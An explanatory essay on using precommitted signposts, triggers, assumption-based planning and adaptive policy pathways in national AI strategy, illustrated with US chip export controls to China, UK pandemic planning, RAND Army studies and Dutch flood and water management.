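# Precommitted signposts and adaptive planning for national AI strategy

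## What are signposts and triggers, and why would a national AI strategy need them?

A signpost is something planners monitor to check whether an assumption behind their policy still holds. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which a specified action or decision starts. For example, a coastal authority might measure the sea level every year and begin work on a higher barrier once the sea has risen by 30 centimetres. The authority can plan this without knowing which year that will happen, but it has to know what to measure, how long a barrier takes to build, and who gives the order.

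Governments face a similar problem with AI, because they must choose a strategy before they have the facts that would settle the choice. One strategy is denial, which means keeping advanced chips, models or know-how from rivals. Another is diffusion, which means spreading one's own AI systems widely, at home and abroad, so that other countries buy them and build on them. A government may pursue both, but they conflict when the customer is a rival. When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced new limits on remote access to American chips, it described the country as committed both to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commerce and to keeping sensitive technology out of uses that threaten national security (BIS, 2026).

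Which strategy serves a country better depends largely on how far AI progress goes and how quickly others can copy it. Suppose that AI systems keep improving until they do most of the work of building their successors, and that rivals need years to reproduce each advance. A country that withholds chips then protects a growing lead, and denial looks wise. If progress slows instead, or if rivals reproduce each new model within months, denial protects very little. The country loses sales, and its rival gains a reason to build chips of its own. Mixed cases are harder to judge: where AI becomes very powerful and copying is also easy, denial buys only a short delay, but a short delay might matter a great deal. (Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman have combined unknowns of this kind into a framework of eight possible worlds.)

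Current evidence does not settle the matter. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) presents US policy as a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of chip controls, with a middle path as the likelier outcome. It treats recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, as central to the debate. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, relayed CNBC's expectation that tighter access to chips, together with limits on distillation (training a model on the outputs of another), could widen the American lead through 2027. Chinese analysts expected tighter controls to partly constrain access to computing power, but thought that demand for affordable AI services could speed up the move to Chinese chips. These expectations could both prove right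 over different periods.

### Deep uncertainty and two ways to plan

Planners speak of deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the likely futures or their probabilities. An insurer that covers thousands of drivers can set a price because it knows roughly how many will crash, even though it does not know which ones. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, defines the term more fully as a situation in which the people involved do not know or cannot agree on how the forces in a system relate to each other, how probable different values of the key variables are, or how to weigh the outcomes.

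All of these disagreements arise over chip exports. Experts dispute whether a ban slows a rival down or pushes it towards self-sufficiency, and when AI will reach given levels of ability. Even if everyone agreed on those points, officials would still differ over how much export revenue to give up for a longer lead.

The traditional approach to planning is "predict-then-act", in which a planner forecasts future conditions and then chooses the policy that does best under the forecast. Lempert and Miro, in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, treat this as a form of optimisation, which seeks the greatest benefit at the least cost. They consider it a good method when uncertainties are small. It is enough, for example, for a post office planning next month's counter staff. When uncertainties are deep, the method can fail, because the policy that is best under the forecast may do very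 badly in a future the planner left out.

In "monitor-and-adapt" planning, the planner looks for a first policy that would do tolerably well in many futures, works out which conditions would make it fail, prepares alternatives, and then watches for signs that it is time to switch. Planners still use forecasts, but rely on them less. The coastal authority doesn't need to predict the year in which the sea will reach 30 centimetres, but it still needs to estimate how fast the water might rise during construction. The approach also costs money, because someone has to watch for the signs and keep the alternatives ready for a danger that may never arrive.

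### The United Kingdom's influenza plan

British planning before COVID-19 is a well-documented case of a forecast that misdirected preparation. From 2005 until just before the pandemic, the government's risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza first among civil emergencies. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% in any year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century. They estimated 750,000 deaths in a "reasonable worst case".

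*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry that Hallett chairs, examined what officials did with this forecast. They grouped risks under single scenarios and had only two for infectious disease, an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other new disease. The 2019 assessment put the influenza scenario at 820,000 deaths and 32.8 million further casualties (half the population), and the other at 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties. Officials had modelled the second scenario on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, and assumed that basic contact tracing would control such an outbreak. They had no scenario for a coronavirus that spread on the scale of influenza.

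The UK had one pandemic strategy, which the Department of Health published in 2011 and never updated. Its premise was that a new virus almost certainly could not be contained, so the health service would have to cope with the deaths, perhaps 210,000 to 315,000 within 15 weeks. Contact tracing was routine for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases, but no one had prepared to run contact tracing, quarantine or border screening for the whole country. When Covid-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned the strategy.

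Hallett thinks the error was letting one scenario represent all pandemics, even though SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had made a larger coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. She does not blame experts for ranking influenza first, and she still regards it as the greatest pandemic risk. The focus on influenza also explains only part of the failure. Hancock told the inquiry that having no plan to prevent a disaster was a significantly bigger mistake. The lack of such a plan would have done harm in an influenza pandemic too.

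Katharine Hammond, who directed the government's emergency-planning secretariat, told the inquiry in defence that it was not reasonable to plan for everything and that her staff did not have the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, and the government's former chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, described a less demanding approach of preparing general capabilities that would be useful in many kinds of pandemic. A monitor-and-adapt plan could have linked such capabilities to a signpost, such as confirmed spread between people of any new respiratory virus, and to a named action, such as expanding contact tracing. The 2011 strategy did call for plans that were flexible and adaptable to many scenarios, but there was no national tracing system for officials to expand.

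Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, see the same habit in government preparations for AI. Officials rank threats by likelihood and impact in risk registers, and they test models for particular dangerous capabilities before release. The UK's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. But AI experts disagree about timelines by orders of magnitude, and a likelihood threshold is a poor filter for risks whose likelihood is so disputed. The comparison with influenza is an analogy, though, and AI may turn out to be easier to foresee than a virus.

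Foreign policy offers further reasons for caution. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) recalls that George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad before the attacks of September 11, that Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions broke out across the Arab world, and that Joe Biden wanted stable relations with Moscow before Russia invaded Ukraine. Policymakers could foresee many of the underlying forces in these cases, but they mostly had no plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. Chorev and Predd conclude that leaders need to be ready to adapt their AI strategies, whether or not they expect much from the technology.

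### A government that sells chips to its rival

An invented case shows how these terms fit together. A government lets its companies sell advanced AI chips to a rival country because it wants the revenue and hopes that access to foreign chips will lead the rival to put less effort into making its own. The government assumes that the sales will not let the rival catch up in AI, and it wants to decide now what would make it stop allowing them.

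The government first has to define failure. Suppose it wants the country's best models to stay at least six months ahead of the rival's. A six-month lead is then the failure point, below which the present policy no longer meets its aim. (Water planners call this an adaptation tipping point.) As a signpost, the government could track how many months the rival's best model takes to match the scores of the country's best model on an agreed set of tests.

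The trigger must be set above six months because changing policy takes time. Lead time is the time between crossing a trigger and the new policy taking effect. If the government needs six months to confirm the result, change the rules and stop deliveries, and the lead shrinks by half a month every month, the lead will shrink by another three months before the halt begins. The trigger therefore has to be at nine months or higher. Even this is optimistic, because chips already in the rival's data centres will keep working after sales end.

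The last term, override, means a decision to suspend, ignore or rewrite a trigger that has been met. A government may override a trigger for good reasons, such as a faulty measurement, or because a halt would spoil a trade negotiation. It can also override a trigger quietly by choosing easier tests.

The United States has been in roughly this position. It introduced controls on advanced chips in 2022 and later tightened them. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China case by case and under security conditions, while the most advanced chips stayed banned. According to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and in November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason,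 that it had stopped shipping.

In this episode, a government that used licences as its signpost would have thought its rival far better supplied than one that used chips in use. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee counted approvals for 879,000 advanced chips from December 2025 through May 2026. Yet in November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland.

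Lead time, too, can be longer than it looks. The new American rule on remote access is meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Officials filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later, on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the decision to act took far longer, since a member of Congress had introduced a bill on the same loophole the year before, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

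### Four degrees of commitment

A government that has chosen a signpost must also choose how firmly to commit to acting on the result. The table shows four degrees of commitment, using the invented government and its nine-month trigger as the example.

| Degree of commitment | What follows when the lead falls to nine months | What it takes to keep selling |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | Analysts tell ministers | Nothing |
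| Review trigger | Ministers must reconsider the sales within 60 days and publish their decision | A decision to continue, with reasons |
| Default trigger | Export licences lapse after 30 days unless the head of government signs a waiver | A public override |
| Automatic trigger | Export licences lapse at once, with no further decision | A change in the law |

Each step down the table makes it harder to leave the policy unchanged. If a busy or divided cabinet fails to act, chip sales continue under watching only but end under a default trigger. The lower rows are forms of precommitment, which makes it difficult or impossible to depart later from a rule chosen now. AI companies have made similar if-then commitments, promising to have particular safeguards in place if a model reaches a particular capability.

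A badly chosen signpost does more harm the more firmly a government has committed to acting on it. If poor tests badly misstate a rival's lead or lag, a government that is only watching the signpost suffers some embarrassment, but one with an automatic trigger cuts off an industry's exports by mistake. An automatic trigger still depends on human judgement, because somebody has to choose the tests and certify the result. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block coordinated action. An automatic trigger would move that dispute from the cabinet to the office that measures the signpost.

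An official statement can resemble a trigger but lack many of the details that would make it work as one. In late November 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. As Tao relays it, the remark includes a condition and the direction of the response, but no number of chips, deadline or body responsible for confirmation. Officials would therefore remain free to decide whether the condition had been met.

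That freedom can be useful, but it also allows delay. Earlier in the month the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, as Newsday reported, and said he understood both sides.

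Any plan to steer AI strategy by signposts therefore raises two questions. Can planners design triggers that are based on something measurable, leave enough time to act and seldom go off by mistake? And would a government act on such a trigger when doing so became inconvenient?

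## How does assumption-based planning turn a plan into a list of things to watch?

A national AI strategy depends on dozens of assumptions about technology, rivals and customers, and no government can watch all of them closely. Assumption-based planning is a method for deciding which ones to watch. Planners take an existing plan, identify its assumptions about the future, and pick out those that could plausibly fail and would force a change of plan if they did. They then choose early signs of each failure and decide in advance how to respond to them.

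In the book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar traces the method to work with Morlie Levin at RAND in 1987 on a problem for the US Army. In a planning exercise called Army 21, the Army was trying to work out how it should fight 30 years later. Its planners had used a form of predict-then-act, extending current trends into a most likely future and planning for that. Dewar, Builder and colleagues argue in a 1993 RAND report, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, that the collapse of the Soviet bloc made such forecasts unreliable even for the next few years. That report was the first to describe the method in its own right.

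Dewar, in *The essence of Assumption-Based Planning*, the opening chapter of the 2002 book, illustrates the five steps with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio:

1. List the plan's assumptions, for example that the guest is free on Friday and that the evening will be warm.
2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan depends heavily on them) and vulnerable (events could overturn them). The guest's availability is load-bearing, and on a first date it is vulnerable too.
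3. Define signposts, such as a forecast of rain.
4. Devise shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold, such as repairing an unreliable car.
5. Devise hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as asking a neighbour today for the loan of a car on Friday.

### Finding the unstated assumptions

Planners easily mistake judgements for facts. Dewar and colleagues cite the statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks, which sounds like a fact, though somebody must have estimated the number indirectly. They therefore treat any claim about the future that a plan depends on as an assumption, however certain it seems. Some assumptions are in the plan because a superior ordered the planners to make them. Others are missing because nobody noticed them or because they were awkward to write down. One Army document, for example, took for granted that the United States would still have a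 separate army 15 years later.

To find assumptions that a plan leaves unstated, planners look for choices in the text and ask what kind of world would make each one right. An army that favours attack over defence probably expects to gain from some feature of future wars. Planners learn much less from a promise to train excellent soldiers, because no army would choose to train bad ones. They also read speeches and testimony, and interview the people who wrote the plan. *Assumption-Based Planning*, The Lateral Lens' summary of the method, repeats Dewar's advice to begin these interviews by asking for general impressions, so that anyone with complaints can raise them first.

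RAND added a more systematic technique when it examined Force XXI, the Army's unfinished concept for operations in the early twenty-first century. In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed matched each claim about the world with the action that responded to it. An assumption with no action showed that the Army still had a decision to make. They also found actions that matched no assumption, which were more interesting because somebody must have had a reason for them and left it out. The most serious weakness they found concerned operations other than war. The Army meant to give well-trained combat troops some extra time and training before such missions, but doubted in its own documents that this would be enough.

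Dewar also suggests showing outsiders a list labeled as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites the outsiders to add something obvious that the planners missed.

### Which assumptions matter?

For Army 21, the RAND team read a draft of the Army's new doctrine, interviewed its writers and agreed with them on 23 assumptions, only 15 of which the documents stated. The team then tested each assumption by asking whether the Army would have to change its plans significantly if the assumption were false. The 1993 report called assumptions that pass this test "important", and Dewar later renamed them load-bearing. The assumption that the Army would fight alongside allies failed the test, even though the Army had spent heavily on preparing to do so, because it could fight alone without changing its operations. But the doctrine would be in serious trouble if American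 long-range weapons stopped being effective, and its writers had never stated the assumption that they would stay effective.

The team next considered which assumptions could fail within 25 to 30 years. They asked a group of RAND analysts and Army officers to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. The participants had to guess what the Army now did, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions. Their questions revealed which changes they thought possible and relevant. One question was whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons or transport, and another was whether the Army had taken on more work at home. Sixteen people started the exercise and 14 completed its three rounds, in which they saw each other's questions and revised their own. By matching the questions to the assumptions, the team identified four assumptions worth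 developing further.

An assumption is vulnerable if it could plausibly fail, even if failure is unlikely. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, or voters at home demanded a withdrawal. It actually failed because the threat disappeared, which planners would not have picked as the most plausible cause.

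### Choosing a signpost

One way to find a signpost is to imagine how an assumption would fail and look for something that would be visible early in that process. Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be genuine, so that an opponent can't easily fake it, and unambiguous. They found the second requirement harder to meet.

In the Army 21 cases, an enemy learning to defeat American long-range weapons would probably demonstrate the technology before issuing it to its forces. Experts knew roughly how long that interval lasts, so a demonstration would tell the Army roughly when to expect the technology in the field. But the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war had come as a surprise, so the team thought the Army should begin some hedging at once.

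Another case supposed that the United Nations would replace the United States as the world's policeman. One UN intervention would be weak evidence of this change, and even seven in a row would not be conclusive. Participants at a three-day workshop on these futures tried hard to name a single event that would clearly signal this one, but failed. The same contrast should hold in AI strategy, where a rival's technical progress should be easier to turn into a signpost than a shift in political alignment.

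Royal Dutch/Shell had more success with a political signpost. The company was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field, an investment that assumed gas prices would stay high. Prices could fall sharply if relations between the Soviet Union and the West improved, because European countries might then drop their informal limit of 35% on the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets. Shell's planners wrote a scenario called the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union reformed its economy and opened to the West. They also named people who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The story comes from a book by the strategist Peter Schwartz, which does not detail how Shell responded to the signpost. Dewar and colleagues had to presume that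 the company followed its plan.

### How much warning is enough?

For each possible action, Dewar and colleagues compare how much warning a signpost would give with how long the action would take. Planners can wait for the signpost if the warning is longer, but should consider acting now if it is shorter. If no warning is likely, planners wait only if the action would still help when started after the assumption had failed.

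The same reasoning gives a latest starting date, which is the earliest plausible date of failure minus the time the action takes. If an assumption could fail in 2000 and the hedge takes five years, work has to start in 1995 even if no signpost has appeared, and that year's budget must fund it. The most distant failure can therefore be the one that needs action first. An assumption that could fail in 20 years needs attention today if the hedge takes 20 years, while one that could fail in ten years can wait if the hedge takes two.

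### Shaping and hedging

The Army's main shaping action to keep its long-range weapons effective was to spend enough on research into precision guidance and stealth, and on ways to defeat an enemy's countermeasures. A shaping action can also hasten an assumption's failure. The workshop participants who studied the world with a stronger United Nations preferred it to the existing one, so they listed steps to help bring it about.

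Hedging takes more work, because planners have to imagine that the assumption has failed and make a new plan for that world. They then ask which parts of the new plan must start today. In the same UN scenario, participants split the Army into a combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for work at home, and a group of regular soldiers to train the reserve.

Shell's hedges were more practical. It tried to cut the cost of the Troll platform, and it avoided buying other oil companies at high prices while its competitors did. When the oil price collapsed, Shell could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. Shell did not use RAND's procedure, though, so its success supports the general idea of hedging against a failed assumption more than the five steps themselves.

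A hedge can also undermine a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal. Standing still and looking fierce may prevent an attack, but backing away to get a head start may provoke one. They conclude that planners must sometimes prepare a hedge in secret, or wait until the shaping action is visibly failing.

### A worked reading of America's AI Action Plan

The following illustration uses three policies from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The assumptions are inferences from the policies, and the signposts and actions are examples of what a planner might propose.

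One policy in the plan is to export complete packages of American AI (chips, models, applications and standards) to countries willing to join an American alliance. The stated reason is that countries unable to buy from the United States will turn to its rivals. A less obvious assumption is that customers who buy the chips will also use the models. If they can run Chinese models on American chips, the United States would earn money from the exports but gain less influence, and Washington would have to rethink what it sells and on what terms.

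The plan also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for new controls on components of chipmaking machines. The new controls make sense only if China can't soon replace those components with its own.

A third policy encourages open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but lets developers decide whether to release their models. It assumes that the harm from misuse will stay small compared with the benefits. This assumption is especially important because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The table narrows the assumption to biological weapons to make it specific enough to watch.

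| Assumption | Event that would break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign buyers of American chips will also use American models | A large customer country adopts Chinese models for its public services | The share of computing time in American-equipped data centres abroad that goes to Chinese models | Pay for open American models that work well in customers' languages | Write security rules for allied data centres that apply to any country's models |
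| China cannot soon replace foreign chipmaking equipment | A Chinese factory makes advanced chips in volume on Chinese machines | Monthly output of working chips from lines without foreign machines | Persuade allied governments to restrict the same components | Build cyber defences for a world in which China has as much computing power |
| Open models will not give decisive help with a biological attack | Users strip the safeguards from an open model and obtain such help | A closed model gives such help in government tests | Fund research on safeguards that users cannot strip out | Require companies that make DNA to screen their orders |

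The signpost for chipmaking is open to manipulation. A Chinese company might exaggerate its output to make the controls look pointless, or hide it to avoid new ones. Beijing's refusal to let Nvidia's H200 chips into the mainland is ambiguous evidence, since it could mean that Chinese chips are now good enough or that Beijing will accept a shortage to help its own industry grow.

The signpost for biological weapons gives warning because open models tend to follow the best closed ones after a delay. Suppose the delay is eight months and a DNA screening law would take 18 months to pass and enforce. A government that waited for the signpost would have the law in force ten months too late, so it should begin work on screening now. It could wait for the signpost before seeking an agreement with developers to hold back a dangerous release, if that agreement would take no more than two months. Both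 conclusions depend on the government seeing the test results promptly, and on no developer reaching the dangerous level first with an open model.

Preparing for failure could weaken the chip policy, too. If Washington prepares publicly for a China with equal computing power, allied governments may ask why their own companies should keep giving up sales.

### Where the method falls short

The AI Action Plan may be a poor candidate for assumption-based planning. It lists more than 90 actions and sets no overall budget, so it leaves many of the hardest choices for later. RAND had this problem when it applied the method to an Army list of every modernisation project worth doing if money were unlimited. The list covered almost anything that could happen, and the assumptions behind it were too general to be useful. Dewar and colleagues concluded that a plan's important assumptions become clear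 only after the planners have made difficult choices. Analysts might therefore learn more about American AI strategy from agency budgets and export-licence decisions than from the plan.

The method also can't produce a strategy. Dewar (2002), in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, concedes this and explains that the method deliberately leaves out the future in which every assumption holds, because that future tends to distract planners from the uncertainties. The explanation is reasonable, but a government still needs another way to make its initial choice between denial and diffusion.

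The method also depends on candour, and officials who have promised that export controls will work may not want to write down how those controls could fail. Dewar and colleagues take no position on whether an organisation should publish its awkward assumptions, but they advise it to review them occasionally, in private if necessary. A former member of a US Central Command red team, a group that challenges its own side's plans, wrote in War on the Rocks that the most dangerous way for a plan to fail is through untested assumptions. The writer added that the American military invested for a time in checking for such risks, then stopped.

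Ian Alexander, a requirements engineer, objects in Scenario Plus' *Book Review* that the method treats failures one at a time, whereas serious accidents in complex systems now need five or more causes. Dewar and colleagues chose this approach for practical reasons, since M vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2^M − 1 combinations, and ten assumptions would therefore require 1,023 analyses instead of ten. They allow exceptions where a combination clearly matters. The AI example contains such a combination. If China could make its own advanced chips and foreign customers already preferred Chinese models, China could offer those customers a complete package of its own. Either failure alone would do much less damage to American exports.

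Evidence that the method improves decisions is thin. Dewar and colleagues thought that no short-term test could prove a planning method, so they proposed to judge theirs by whether planners found it useful. They called it a success by that standard, but planners can find a tool useful even when it makes no difference to results. Dewar later offered some cases. In one, from late 2000, the method showed that a manufacturing company was counting on continued economic growth, and its head of planning agreed to think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished, which left it, in Dewar's words, "not entirely surprised" but not fully prepared.

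Independent research suggests that the larger difficulty comes after a signpost appears. Rydmark's *Supporting the Assessment of Assumptions in Command and Control* cites two studies in which military staffs received information that the assumptions behind their plans no longer held, but did not change the plans in time. Rydmark suggests that the staffs failed to notice the invalid assumptions because they lacked a good technique for assessing them. Some research indicates that choosing early signs for crucial assumptions helps, but Rydmark calls those results limited and uncertain.

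Iley and Bil compare planning methods for long-lived equipment in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, and criticise assumption-based planning for lacking continuous review once planning is over. Under the 1993 report, planners are expected to repeat the exercise in each planning cycle and to find a suitable body to monitor each signpost, such as an intelligence agency for foreign technology. The organisation's leaders choose the actions, but the report sets no deadline for that choice and does not require them to respond when a signpost appears. The method alone therefore commits a government only to watching. Adaptive pathways, a method from water planning, adds a date by which somebody has to decide.

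## How do adaptive pathways fix the time by which a decision must be taken?

An adaptive pathway is a sequence of policies in which each policy takes over before the previous one stops working. Planners calculate the latest date for a decision by estimating when the present policy will fail and subtracting the time they need to put its successor in place. For example, the Thames Barrier is a set of movable gates that protects London from tidal floods. On current projections, an upgraded or new barrier has to be working by 2070. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction, so the design has to be chosen by 2040.

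Dutch planners began to work this way after new national climate scenarios appeared in 2006 and they had to update every plan that relied on the old ones. They first asked how much change a policy could withstand, instead of starting from a climate forecast. A dike that is safe up to one metre of sea-level rise has the same limit in every scenario, but the date when the sea reaches that limit varies.

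### Two methods joined together

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two earlier methods. The first is adaptive policymaking, which Warren Walker and others described in 2001 and which grew out of assumption-based planning. Planners write a basic plan, add shaping and hedging actions, and attach triggers to signposts. They also decide in advance what type of response should follow each trigger. A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, a corrective action adjusts it, and a capitalising action exploits an unexpected opportunity. If the plan's assumptions have clearly failed, planners reassess the whole plan. But the method gives little help in deciding how to order actions, or whether to hedge now or rely on a trigger later.

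The second method, adaptation pathways, shows how policies can be sequenced. Planners run each policy through many scenarios to estimate its "sell-by date", the time at which it reaches its failure point. The estimate is a range, such as 40 to 60 years from now, and Haasnoot and colleagues think a roughly right answer is good enough. Planners then draw the policies as lines on a diagram like a metro map. A line ends where its policy fails, and interchange stations show which other policies are still available. The map doesn't show which line a government should take or how to turn that choice into a plan.

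### A route map for a Dutch lake

The combined method has ten steps. Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated them with the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for large parts of the Netherlands. They simplified the case heavily and estimated most dates from expert judgement and earlier modelling.

Planners first define success. In this case it meant no floods for 100 years, a water shortage no more than about once in ten years, and no harm to nature. The exact target greatly affects how long a policy is expected to last. The first estimate was that the present policy would meet its aims for about 30 years. Later model runs showed that this estimate matched a much stricter standard of one shortage in 100 years, and that the policy might last about 50 years if one shortage in ten years was acceptable. Policymakers sometimes prefer vague targets, but then nobody can calculate when a policy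 will fail to meet them.

Next, the planners list the alternatives and estimate how long each would work. The table shows some of the alternatives for water supply. Lake levels are relative to the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level.

| Option | Works until about | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the present lake level more flexibly | 2030–2040 | Little or none |
| Raise the lake to 0.1 m in spring, with existing structures | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
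| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Raise the lake to 0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Raise the lake to 1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |

Planners then connect the options into routes and remove those that make no sense. Starting with the largest project is usually a mistake, because that project may turn out to be unnecessary and will still be available later. Some choices also rule out others. For example, if the government controls floods by installing large pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, it can no longer store extra water by raising the lake.

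People with different values will prefer different routes, but those routes may begin in the same way. Haasnoot and colleagues drew one route for people who trust government control, one for people who put the environment first and one for people who favour markets. All three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step. The decisions that need a date are those where the routes separate.

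The last step is to keep the later options open and to choose signposts and triggers. The lake would not need to be raised before about 2080, but careless building on the shore could make raising it impossible much sooner, so the government would need planning rules now. Engineers who replace an old sluice could also design the new one for a higher lake.

The deadline for a decision depends on when the present policy will fail and how long its successor takes to implement. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, call this deadline a decision node, and each possible successor has its own. If a policy fails in 2060, a successor that takes 25 years to implement must be chosen by 2035, and one that takes ten years by 2050. A government that lets 2035 pass without a decision has therefore ruled out the slower option, perhaps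 without noticing.

### Early signal, trigger and failure point

A date calculated today will move as the sea rises faster or slower than expected, so planners also need observations that show when the deadline is near. They commonly use an early signal, at which officials start preparing and consulting, and a trigger, at which they decide. Both should come before the failure point.

In 2018 researchers designed a sequence of early signal, trigger and failure point for six places on the New Zealand coast. Each stage would be reached when the sea rose to a given flood level five times in ten years. For the failure point, they chose a level that the sea now reaches about once in a century. The trigger was a lower level, with a 5% chance of occurring in any year today, and the early signal was lower still, with an 18% chance. At today's sea level, one would expect about two floods of the signal's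 height in a decade, so five would suggest that something had changed.

Across all six sites and three scenarios of sea-level rise, the median start of the ten-year period was 2030 for the signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the failure point. Eleven years between trigger and failure is not long if the next policy is to relocate a town. The researchers were 80% confident that the signal would come before the failure point, but only 50% confident that the trigger would. A more cautious trigger might go off decades too early.

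The New Zealand design also worked poorly elsewhere. In Zanzibar, where tides dominate the highest water levels, the early signals were already occurring and left little time to prepare. In Galveston, Texas, where storm surges dominate, the New Zealand failure point was unlikely to be reached before 2200, although rarer surges there do severe damage. The researchers had to choose new thresholds for each type of coast. They also recommended adding social signals, such as insurers withdrawing cover, because the physical signals overlapped so much.

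### Does the warning come in time?

Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues (2015) used simulations to test signposts on the Rhine in *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation illustrated for water management*. From weather records for 1961 to 1995, they generated 20 artificial weather series for 2001 to 2100 that differed only by chance. They added moderate climate change to one copy of the set and stronger change to another, then calculated the river's daily flow in each run. A signpost gave a signal when its value fell outside the range of the 20 runs without climate change. The table shows when this happened under the stronger change.

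| Signpost | Half of the runs give a signal | All runs give a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Average flow, July to October | 2024 | 2036 |
| Days with flow below 1,200 cubic metres per second | 2029 | 2050 |
| Number of times the national drought committee is active | 2065 | 2079 |
| Low flow expected once in ten years | 2078 | 2096 |
| Peak flow expected once in ten years | 2050 | Not by 2100 |
| Average flow, December to March | Not by 2100 | Not by 2100 |

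The best signpost, average summer flow, took more than 20 years to show the change in half of the runs and 35 years in all of them. Floods and severe droughts, which matter most to the public, made poor signposts because they are rare and vary so much by chance. With the once-in-ten-years low flow, a signal could even appear and later disappear. Under moderate climate change, none of the five low-flow signposts tested gave a signal before 2100 in even half of the runs. There were probably false alarms too. In one run with moderate change, average summer flow left the natural range in 2003, when the simulated climate had hardly begun to change.

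Haasnoot and colleagues judged that a signal in 2024 would be early enough for the next decisions in the Dutch national water plan. The margin would be much smaller for flood protection around the IJsselmeer. In related simulations, the present policy there failed after a median of about 25 years under stronger climate change and 30 years under moderate climate change. Without climate change, it failed after about 55 years because of chance variation in the weather.

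The date of a warning also depends on how much proof officials demand. In their 2018 analysis, Haasnoot and colleagues used a conventional statistical test with a 5% significance level and did not expect a signal from average summer flow until around 2035 to 2045. They suggest grading signals by strength. A weak signal, with a significance level of up to 25%, could justify research or preparation, while a strong one, below 5%, could justify a large investment. But construction of a flood defence that takes 20 to 30 years to build may have to start on a weak signal.

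In *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019) examined both kinds of error for the Afsluitdijk, the 32-kilometre dam between the IJsselmeer and the sea. Dutch safety standards allow it to fail once in 10,000 years. In their adaptive plan, the government would raise the dam if the risk grew to once in 5,000 years, and could replace part of it with a more natural shoreline if the risk fell to once in 12,000 years. For each signpost, they calculated how moving the trigger changed the chances of a false alarm and a miss.

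The obvious signpost, the rate of sea-level rise averaged over ten years, detected faster sea-level rise with very little error but was almost useless if the danger came from stronger storms. The highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years, could detect both dangers, and a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres kept the expected cost of errors lowest. This second signpost couldn't reliably show when the dam had become safer than necessary, because the difference between once in 10,000 and once in 12,000 years is so small. Data from four neighbouring stations improved the result, though a noticeable risk of error remained. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the calculation treated the stations as independent and one storm can affect all of them.

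Raso and colleagues present these errors as curves, so they give no single rate at which signals come late. They advise checking the curves before adopting an adaptive plan. If no trigger keeps both errors acceptably low, a government may do better to build a stronger dam at the start.

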